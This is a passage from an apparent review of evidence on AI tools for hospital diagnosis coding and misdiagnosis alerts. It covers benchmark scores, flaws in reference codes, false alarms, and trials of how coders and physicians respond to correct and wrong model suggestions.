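CodeSeeker did much better than the classifier on rare codes because it does not need training examples for each one, but it failed almost completely on injuries. If a man breaks his wrist falling from a ladder at home, the full set of codes covers the fracture, the fall and the place where it happened. The guidelines call for the place code, but the wording of the note may not prompt a search for it. CodeSeeker follows a fixed sequence and can't return to the index when one code requires another. Its score on injuries is so low that most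 of the right codes were probably never among the candidates it chose from.

The freer agent recovered part of the loss but did no better than PLM-ICD, a classifier that uses no guidelines. For common injury codes, PLM-ICD did clearly better. Depending on the type of code, 66% to 86% of the injury-related codes that the freer agents missed had never appeared in any of their searches.

Yock and colleagues ran the freer agent with six language models. The agent could submit only codes that a search had returned, so it could not invent any, but only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes matched the hospital's. The agent had opened the official entry for between 74% and 95% of the false positives before submitting them. An entry confirms that a code exists and shows which rules apply to it, but it doesn't show whether the patient has the condition or whether the condition affected the stay.

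Lookup tools are still worth having. Without them, Opus 4.6 fell from 35.4% to 18.2% on rare codes.

### A vendor's study and a public leaderboard

Symphony is Corti's commercial successor to the agent by Motzfeldt and colleagues. Edin and colleagues, all of Corti, tested it on five sets of notes, letting it choose from the whole classification instead of a short list of codes. They compared it with the general models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without coding tools.

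| Notes | Symphony, micro-F1 | Best general model, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US clinic visits | 64.1% | 59.0% (Claude) |
| US intensive care stays (MDACE) | 55.0% | 52.3% (Gemini) |
| US clinic notes, private | 65.2% | 59.0% (GPT) |
| US emergency department notes, private | 44.5% | 42.5% (GPT) |
| UK neurology notes, private | 32.9% | 18.1% (GPT) |

Symphony came first on every set, although by less than three points on two of them. Corti developed Symphony, chose the comparisons and holds three of the five datasets, so outsiders can repeat only part of the study. Corti tested Claude only on the simulated visits because it couldn't obtain a version that met American privacy rules.

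Symphony's precision on the emergency department notes was 54.3%, so nearly half of its suggested codes did not match the provider's, although the company describes it as ready for deployment. Edin and colleagues argue that F1 can understate how useful a tool is, because a system might code common, simple cases almost perfectly and still get a moderate overall score. That is plausible, but a hospital would benefit only if the system could reliably tell which cases were simple, and the study does not test whether it can.

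*MedCode* (2026) is a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. It uses 2,755 anonymized patient records with discharge summaries, progress notes and consultants' notes. These records are closer to what a hospital coder sees than a discharge summary alone. Two certified coders coded each record independently, without AI, and then resolved their differences.

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 63.57%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.80%. Newer general models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80%, almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 48.49%, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 52.73%. A hospital therefore can't assume that upgrading to a new model will improve its coding, even if that model is better at most other tasks.

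Most errors on MedCode were diagnoses that the model missed altogether. Yuan and colleagues report results that fit this pattern, although they stress near misses, such as a code for the wrong knee. The best model in their simple-prompt test scored 43.0% when only exact codes counted and 53.8% when codes from the same branch of the classification, up to two levels higher, also counted. Near misses thus accounted for about a fifth of the gap between the exact-code score and a perfect score.

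Models in the MedCode test were notably weak on mental health codes such as depression, and on codes for circumstances that affect a patient's health, such as a history of smoking. Motzfeldt and colleagues had found the same weakness a year earlier in their agent, which overlooked words like "depression" and "anxiety" and phrases such as "quit smoking". Since the two tests used different models and records, the weakness probably isn't limited to one system. Coding with such models would make mental illness look rarer in public statistics than it is.

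Vals AI marks each correct code as found, mismatched or missing, and does not mention a penalty for extra codes in its published method. If there is no such penalty, the score resembles recall, and a model could raise it by listing every diagnosis that seems possible.

### Errors in the reference codes

An accuracy score is reliable only if the reference codes are right. Singh and colleagues describe a patient with high blood pressure who was admitted with headache, fatigue and fever. The hospital's codes included hyperlipidemia, or high blood fats, which the discharge summary never mentioned. The model, given only that summary, assigned high blood pressure but lost points for leaving out hyperlipidemia, even though the coding rules required it to do so.

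A reference code may lack support in a given note because the hospital's coder found the diagnosis elsewhere in the chart. When Edin and colleagues tested notes one at a time, they noticed that this support was often missing, so they joined all the notes from a stay. Many researchers cannot do this with MIMIC-IV, where they typically use only the discharge summary.

Records can also omit codes that apply, and a model's correct suggestion then counts as a false positive. In the Danish hospital data, most of the self-harm codes that the model suggested and staff had not entered turned out to be right. Some of the false positives in the study by Yock and colleagues may also be conditions that hospital staff failed to code. The 74% to 95% figure therefore shows how the agents arrived at disputed codes, but not how many of those codes were wrong.

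Faulty reference codes also favor some designs over others. PLM-ICD was trained on codes from the same Boston hospital that supplied the test records, so it could learn that hospital's coding habits, including the bad ones, and score higher by repeating them. It scored 24.8% on the clinic notes of Yuan and colleagues, where two experts had coded every visit. The move from hospital to clinic must account for much of the drop from its hospital score, but some of it may have occurred because repeating the hospital's habits no longer raised the score.

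Even careful coders disagree, and few studies measure how often. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medical expert at Oracle, which sells health record software, recoded 117 outpatient visits and disagreed with the professional coder on 65 of them (56%). These codes describe how complex a visit was, which takes more judgment than naming a disease, so the disagreement rate for diagnosis codes may well be lower. The 56% figure also reflects only one expert's opinion.

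Motzfeldt and colleagues cite a much more reassuring figure for diagnosis codes. On the hospital records in MDACE, agreement between coders was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, this was measured after the coders had gone through a process to resolve their differences. It shows that professionals can reach a common answer, but it is little evidence of how often they would choose the same codes when working alone.

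People also disagree with earlier reference codes. Edin and colleagues cite a review of 32 studies in which the median accuracy of the primary diagnosis code was 80.3%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 63.3% and 94.1%. A tool that scored 80% against one coder's work might be wrong in a fifth of its codes, or it might be as good as the coder. Scoring a second person on the same records would help show which is true. Without that score, it is hard to say how far a score of 64% falls short of human work.

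### Short code lists and merged categories

Many published scores come from tests on the 50 most common codes. This makes the task easier because the tool has fewer wrong options and the test leaves out every diagnosis outside the list. In the sample of Singh and colleagues, an average stay had 13.2 codes, of which only 5.3 were among the top 50.

Scores fall sharply when a model must choose from more codes. Singh and colleagues trained a model to work down the classification from chapter to category to code, with software that offered it only valid choices. The model scored 70.9% on 50 codes and 52.7% on 15,761. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PLM-ICD's score fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, and its macro-F1 fell from 68.3% to 23.7%. Symphony scored about ten points lower on the simulated clinic visits when it had to choose from the whole classification instead of the 225 codes that occurred in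 the dataset.

A tool can also score well on a short list of codes without making the distinctions that hospital coding requires. If the list has only one diabetes code, any mention of diabetes leads to the right answer, but a hospital's coder has to determine the type of diabetes and its complications.

Some studies go further and merge different diagnoses into one answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, took MIMIC-IV stays with one of the ten most common primary diagnosis codes and grouped the codes into seven categories. Their system named the correct category in 88.9% of test cases, or 91.8% under a looser rule that also accepted certain mix-ups between heart and kidney categories.

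One category combines sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with urinary tract infection. A system that mistakes a urinary infection for sepsis therefore gets full credit under both rules. HCC Buddy's *An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories* (2026), an article on a website for coders, quotes an earlier version of the study that states this explicitly. The article adds that a sepsis code raises the payment to a Medicare Advantage plan, but a code for an unspecified urinary infection does not. Another category combines heart attacks with unexplained chest pain.

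Liu and colleagues set out to study how language models represent patient records, and they say their system is not meant to code on its own. In their paper, a simple statistical program based on the words in the record reached 88.7% accuracy, practically the same as the 27-billion-parameter language model, which suggests that the task is not very hard. Accuracy near 90% on such a task gives almost no information about whether a tool could produce a correct bill.

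### What the tests can show about the safety conditions

Tests on past records are well suited to checking condition 1, that the codes are complete, supported by the record and allowed by the rules. The results so far are poor for any tool that would submit codes without review. Errors in the reference codes can't fully explain this, because scores are hardly better where coders took special care. The best model scored about 64% on MedCode, and Symphony scored about the same on the double-coded clinic visits. The evidence on whether codes follow the rules is weaker, because most benchmarks record only whether a code matches the reference, not why a mismatch occurred.

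Testing condition 2, that errors do not lean towards higher payment, requires a different kind of score, but published precision and recall allow a rough count of extra and missed codes. The table shows the estimated counts for each tool per 100 reference codes.

| Tool and notes | Found | Missed | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, MIMIC-IV | 57 | 43 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt, MDACE | 66 | 34 | 87 |
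| Symphony, MDACE | 62 | 38 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt, clinic visits | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Symphony, clinic visits | 75 | 25 | 59 |

PLM-ICD misses more codes than it adds, while GPT-5.4 and Symphony add more than they miss. The added codes are a concern because an extra secondary diagnosis can raise the payment for a hospital stay and seldom lowers it. This pattern doesn't prove a bias toward higher payments, since many extra codes, such as those for symptoms, don't affect the payment. To test for that bias, researchers would have to run the tool's codes and the correct codes through the payment software and compare the resulting payments. None of these studies reports doing so.

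A developer can also change the balance between extra and missed codes without affecting the F1 score. *LearnActCoder* describes a GPT-5 system that received written lessons drawn from earlier mistakes. On 250 MIMIC-IV stays, its precision rose from 36.1% to 40.3% and its recall fell from 48.0% to 44.8%, with no significant change in F1. Two versions of a tool with the same F1 could therefore affect a hospital's bills quite differently.

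Condition 6 requires that performance hold across patient groups, sites and rare conditions, and the tests have already found clear failures. The classifiers fail on rare codes, CodeSeeker fails on injury codes, and several general models are weak on mental health codes. Performance also varies within a single organization. At the American provider that supplied Corti's private data, GPT-5.4 with only a prompt scored 58.8% on clinic notes and 42.5% on emergency department notes.

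A hospital therefore can't rely on a score from another hospital, or even from another of its own departments. These benchmarks also don't compare accuracy between patients of different ages, sexes or ethnic groups, so a tool could miss far more diagnoses in one group than in another and its published score wouldn't show it.

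## Tests of misdiagnosis detection on past and written cases

Misdiagnosis alerts are harder to test on past records than coding tools. Every billed hospital stay comes with a list of codes, however flawed, but few records have a diagnosis marked as wrong. Many researchers have therefore tested models on related tasks that are easier to score.

The surgical patient whose low hemoglobin was attributed to dilution illustrates three different tasks. In case solving, a researcher gives a model her findings and asks what is wrong with her. In planted-error detection, the researcher replaces the diagnosis in a correct note with a wrong one and checks whether the model flags it. An alert system has a third task, which is to look for real misdiagnoses in ordinary records and decide when to interrupt someone. Because the diagnosis in an ordinary record is usually right, a model can be excellent at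 the first two tasks and still send mostly false alarms.

### Solving a case

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes a language model work through a case step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects difficult, instructive cases. The doctor or program being evaluated gets two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another language model has the case file and provides findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the patient never had, this model generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

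MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors, including one who ranks the likely diseases, one who looks for contrary evidence and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

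The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the journal's cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was 80% accurate and the physicians 47%. In the 2025 version, the physicians could not look anything up and averaged 20%. They were all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist.

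For alerts, the choice of patients matters more than the comparison with doctors. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. The test also required MAI-DxO to name a disease, not to judge whether an earlier diagnosis was wrong.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's visit, OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each gave a list of possible diagnoses as a second opinion. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

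| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The o1 model dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to the claim that o1 had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He pointed out that nobody in the study made decisions in real time.

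These totals also give little indication of how an alert would perform. Suppose Physician 1 had been treating the patients, and an alert had gone out whenever o1's diagnosis differed. On admission, the physician was right in 60 of the 76 cases and o1 in 62. Those totals would be the same whether the alerts had corrected two mistakes and flagged no correct diagnoses, or corrected 16 mistakes and flagged 14 correct diagnoses. A hospital would need to know both counts before turning the alert on.

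### Finding a planted error

The usual test of whether models can find planted errors is MEDEC, a set of 3,848 clinical texts. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the errors concern the diagnosis, management, treatment, drugs or the organism behind an infection. The model has to say whether a text contains an error, identify the sentence that contains it and correct it. Each text has at most one error, which *MEDIC* (2024) names as a limitation. In *MEDEC* (2024), which introduced the test, doctors did better than the models.

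Newer models have outperformed specialists on at least one test of this kind. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study by May and colleagues that tested models on 1,000 synthetic cancer scenarios. In complex simulated discharge summaries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%, so a hospital that keeps its records in-house can't assume its model will match Gemini 2.5 Pro.

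Targeted Oncology mentions false positives as a concern but gives no rate, which makes the 97.8% hard to interpret.

Planted errors are probably also easier to find than real ones. If a researcher changes "blood loss" to "dilution" in a finished note, the rest of the note still describes treatment for blood loss and conflicts with the altered sentence. A surgeon who mistakes blood loss for dilution writes the whole note on that assumption and may not order the tests that would prove it wrong, so the evidence against the misdiagnosis may never enter the record.

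*MedErrBench* (2026) criticizes researchers' reliance on MEDEC, which is in only one language and covers few types of error. The newer benchmark has texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, which helps show whether a model works in more than one language. Its errors, however, are still ones that people added to the texts.

Some researchers use "missed diagnosis" for a disease that the doctor recognized but left off the discharge list. Finding such coding omissions does not show that a tool can find misdiagnoses. Even this task produces many false alarms. In *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis*, models that read the record one section at a time often reported a normal heart rhythm, a risk of disease or a procedure as a missing diagnosis.

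### Finding a real misdiagnosis

Hospitals already search for real misdiagnoses with electronic triggers (e-triggers), which are rules that select records with a warning sign, such as a patient being admitted within three days of going home from the emergency department. Clinicians then read the selected records and find no diagnostic error in most of them. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* reports that three e-triggers selected 2,937 records at five emergency departments. Reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 76 of these records (2.6%).

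*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could do some of this sorting, using 288 records that two e-triggers had selected at nine Massachusetts hospitals. In 191 records, the patient had left the emergency department and returned for admission within 72 hours. In the other 97, a patient admitted to an ordinary ward had needed intensive care within 24 hours. Two emergency physicians read every record, including those the models did not flag, and together confirmed 39 errors.

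In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied narrower rules to records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One rule flagged patients at risk of stroke who went home after an emergency visit for dizziness and were admitted to hospital within 30 days with a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. The other flagged patients with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature who went home and were admitted within ten days. The team then trained a conventional statistical program, not a language model, to separate real errors from false alarms.

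| Records selected by the rule | Errors confirmed, rule alone | Errors confirmed among records the software also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Return for admission within 72 hours | 11.0% | 17–24% (six language models) |
| Ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 18.6% | 26–55% (six language models) |
| Dizziness, then stroke | 48% | 92% (statistical program) |
| Abdominal pain, then admission | 30% | 93% (statistical program) |

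The figures above 90% are less reliable than the much lower figures for the language models. They include records on which the program had trained, and Zimolzak and colleagues used only records with clear evidence for or against an error. The program could help a hospital review past errors, but it couldn't have warned the emergency doctor, because it also used data from the later hospital stay.

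The language models differed mainly in how readily they flagged a record. Among the returning patients, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found 18 of the 21 errors but also flagged 75 of the 170 records without errors. In the intensive care group, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged only 11 records, 6 of them correctly, and missed 12 of the 18 errors.

Each model also estimated the probability of an error, which lets researchers compare the models without fixing a threshold. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a random record with an error a higher probability than a random record without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the returning patients, all six models scored between 0.65 and 0.73, so a hospital could change the threshold to reduce either missed errors or false alarms, but could not greatly reduce both.

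Agreement with doctors was a misleading measure of quality. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the individual physicians, yet it found only 10 of the 39 errors. Since most records have no error, a model can agree with reviewers most of the time by rarely flagging any.

The models could still save reviewers time. Marks and colleagues estimate that having a model sort the records first would have cut reading time from 24 hours to 12.2 while still catching at least 80% of the errors. They chose the sorting thresholds using the same records they used for the estimate, so a hospital would probably save somewhat less time.

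### Overdue follow-up scans

A diagnostic failure is much easier to detect when a radiologist recommends another scan, for example to check whether a spot on the lung has grown, and nobody schedules it. The software only has to find the recommendation, not judge whether a doctor was wrong.

Parkland Health in Dallas built a language model tool to find recommendations for follow-up imaging in radiologists' notes, according to Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging*. The team tested it on a random sample of 10,000 notes and then on another 120,000 imaging studies over three months. It identified 97% of the recommendations. The hospital's previous system, which relied on radiologists using standard templates, correctly flagged 83 cases, while the new tool flagged 513. The new tool was 94% accurate in recording when the scan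 was due, what type it should be and which diagnosis had prompted it.

Staff scheduled more scans as a result. Radiology Business does not report how many of those scans found a disease or how many patients would have come back anyway, so the benefit to patients is unclear. But this evidence supports use more strongly than any of the general misdiagnosis tests do, because a reviewer can check each flag against a sentence in the radiologist's report.

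### Harm from omissions and from wrong actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the potential harm from bad advice and from omissions separately. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic.

Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. The most serious errors were omitting an action rated 9 and recommending one rated 1. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

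Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested, but it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only wrong actions.

*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models on a different set of scenarios. Average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for harm by wrong action.

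The NOHARM figures may overstate the danger somewhat. The scoring software often counted an action as omitted when the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The measure of potential harm also assumes that a doctor treats the answer as complete. However, the test is easier than issuing alerts in one respect, because a doctor has already asked for help, so the model never has to decide whether to interrupt.

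### Deciding whether a diagnosis was wrong

All the figures for real misdiagnoses depend on reviewers' judgment. Many reviewers use the Safer Dx instrument, a questionnaire about the diagnostic process. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two physicians used its 13-item version. They rated each item from 1 to 7, and the last item was whether the doctors had missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis. A rating of 5 or more meant an error, 1 or 2 meant no error, and 3 or 4 meant "unsure". Senior physicians helped settle the unsure cases and the disagreements.

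In the study by Marks and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on 81.9% of records. They disagreed on the other 52, more than the 39 that were finally counted as errors. If each reviewer had labeled a random 13.5% of records as errors, matching the final share, they would still have agreed on about 77% of records. Some of the models' false alarms may therefore be errors that another pair of physicians would have confirmed, and some of their misses may not be errors.

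Agreement figures also depend on what counts as agreement. The physicians scoring second opinions for Brodeur and colleagues gave the same score only 54% of the time. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but they counted three physicians as agreeing if they rated an action 7, 8 and 9.

Hindsight can also bias reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a dizzy patient had a stroke a week later will more easily see the warning signs in the first note, and may blame the doctor for missing something that was not clear at the time. E-triggers add to this problem because they select patients who later got worse or came back. The inpatient reviewers tried to limit it by reading each record in chronological order, starting with what was known at admission. That probably helps, but a reviewer who reaches the end can still go back and change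 the rating.

The third problem is that reviewers who read only flagged records never see the misdiagnoses the system failed to flag. Zimolzak and colleagues reviewed only flagged records, as did the experts who rated 1,000 red alerts from working clinics for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

### Evidence on conditions 3, 4 and 6

Condition 3 requires alerts to find enough of the serious misdiagnoses among all patients. Marks and colleagues counted the models' misses only among records that an e-trigger had already selected. A patient whose overlooked cancer was found a year later at another hospital would not be in the data. The reviewers also counted errors regardless of harm, so the results don't show whether the models found the serious ones. The evidence from teaching cases is not encouraging. Brodeur and colleagues found that an early version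 of o1 had no statistically significant advantage over physicians in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

None of these tests can establish condition 4, that acting on alerts does more good than harm, because no clinician acted on the output while treating a patient. They do give a rough idea of how much good a true alert would have to do. Among the returning patients, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 75 false flags and 18 true ones, so a true alert would have to do more than four times as much good as a false one does harm. Errors were unusually common among those patients. If 5% of all visits involved an error and the model detected errors equally well, it would produce nearly ten false alerts for every true one. GPT-5 produced slightly more true flags than false ones in the intensive care group, but with only 11 flags, that could easily be luck.

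Condition 6, that performance holds across patient groups, sites and rare conditions, already looks doubtful within a single hospital network. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the errors among returning patients and 22% of those in the intensive care group. The study is too small to compare patient groups. For example, it included 27 Black patients, who would have about four errors at the overall rate. In the NOHARM test, every model also did worse when the researchers changed details that specialists considered irrelevant to the right advice.

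An older sepsis alert shows how much a model's accuracy can drop at a new hospital. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, offered hospitals a model, not a language model, that warned of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the threshold they examined, the model would have sent alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis, only 7% were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time from their doctors.

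## Experiments on how coders and clinicians respond to suggestions

Hospitals usually rely on a person to catch the mistakes of a coding tool or an alert system. Condition 5 requires that reviewers actually catch them. A test on past records cannot check this, because nobody acts on the output. Researchers have therefore given suggestions to coders and clinicians and recorded their responses, though far more often for diagnosis than for coding.

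### Coders with and without a tool

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a coding assistant called Easy-ICD. Of more than 100 coders invited, 15 from Norway and Sweden finished. Each person coded ten long discharge summaries, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. One group used the tool only for the short summaries, and the other used it only for the long ones.

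Easy-ICD uses BERT, the older kind of language model that the PLM-ICD classifier also uses. The model had learned 415 codes for digestive diseases from Swedish hospital records. The tool listed five to seven codes for each note, and the coder chose among them.

On long notes, the median coding time was 270 seconds by hand and 121.5 seconds with the tool. Chomutare and colleagues estimated the typical saving at 123 seconds, or 46%. On short notes, people took slightly longer with the tool (119 seconds against 101.5), but this difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher with the tool on both long notes (67% against 62%) and short notes (70% against 60%), but neither difference was statistically significant. On long notes, the results are compatible with anything from an 11-point loss in accuracy to a 20-point gain.

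The tool's effect on speed may well be smaller than 46%. The notes were Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long ones by hand were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had the tool. The mostly Norwegian group was slower on both sets, first without the tool and then with it. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on long and short notes, the medians allow a rough correction. Let *g* be how many times as long the mostly Norwegian group takes, and *t* how many times as long coding takes by hand:

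g × t = 270 / 121.5 ≈ 2.22

g / t = 119 / 101.5 ≈ 1.17

This gives a *g* of about 1.6 and a *t* of about 1.4, so the tool would cut coding time by roughly 27%. Chomutare and colleagues believe the saving is larger on long notes, but 15 people are too few to confirm this.

The trial did not test coders with deliberately wrong suggestions. Easy-ICD must have made some mistakes, and the software logged whether coders accepted, changed or ignored its suggestions. But the published results don't show how often coders accepted a wrong one.

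An earlier tool in Taiwan improved accuracy without saving time. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021), eight coders' median F1 rose from 83.2% without the tool to 92.2% with it. All eight used the tool second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Two of them did slightly worse with the tool.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run during routine work at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Ten certified coders coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, working by hand or with one of three models in a random weekly rotation. They did not know which model they were using. An eleventh coder, close to retirement, left the trial rather than use the AI interface.

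All three models saved coders time. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most, although it found only 42% of the correct codes on these records, while BioMistral, the most accurate model, found more than 70%. About two-thirds of the suggestions from HAN, an older neural network, were wrong, yet coders still finished sooner with it than by hand. If they had checked and replaced every wrong code, HAN should have saved them little time. They may have ignored its list and used the key terms it highlighted in the notes, or they may have let wrong codes through. Dai and colleagues conclude that accuracy held up, but they mainly report the accuracy of the models' output, not of the codes that coders finally entered with and without help.

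No published experiment seems to have measured how many deliberately planted wrong diagnosis codes coders catch. The catch rates used earlier to compare the levels of autonomy (40, 20 or none of 50 errors) are therefore guesses. The closest evidence comes from people who label data. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that their attitude to AI was a better predictor than demographic factors of how well they worked with AI suggestions. A hospital that pilots a coding tool with enthusiastic volunteers may therefore misjudge how the rest of the department will use it.

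### Physicians with and without a model

The first trials for diagnosis tested whether a language model helps physicians at all. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians, some of whom could consult a model. Access did not significantly improve their scores. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access had good advice available and made little use of it.

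Later results were better. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital press release, describes a trial in which physicians with a chatbot did better on patient-care tasks and spent more time on each case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians on the cases from the 2024 trial, with the same scoring. Its version of GPT-4 analyzed each case separately from the physician, then showed where the two agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

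Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after they had also seen the model's analysis. A second group, who saw the model's analysis before giving their own, scored 85%. The model alone did about as well as in the 2024 trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the physicians and the model worked together rather than to a better model.

After physicians saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Because the model was usually right, these trials provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong, which researchers can measure only by introducing errors deliberately.

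### When the advice is wrong

The largest losses in accuracy come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

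In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from ChatGPT-4o in 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

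Physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. For the leading diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the loss in each of those was about twice as large:

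reasoning score: 14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

leading diagnosis: 18.3 × 6/3 ≈ 37 points

The course did not fully protect the physicians from the model's errors. But the comparison group also had a model, one without errors, so the trial does not show that physicians would have done better without a model.

When a doctor agrees with a model's wrong suggestion, the suggestion is not always the cause, because a case that misleads a model can mislead a doctor too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in the background every time, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some consultations, chosen at random.

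When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor could not. Only the 17-point difference can be an effect of seeing the suggestion, and it was not statistically significant. Counting every match as automation bias would have overstated the bias about threefold. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without it could not look anything up, and one of the study's affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

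The people who gain most from a model seem to be those least able to notice when it is wrong. In a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues with nearly 800 people, wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students fell in between, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's university department. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's suggestions. The less experienced physicians improved, but the specialists did not. When the model's list left out the correct disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse.

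### Why people accept one tool and ignore another

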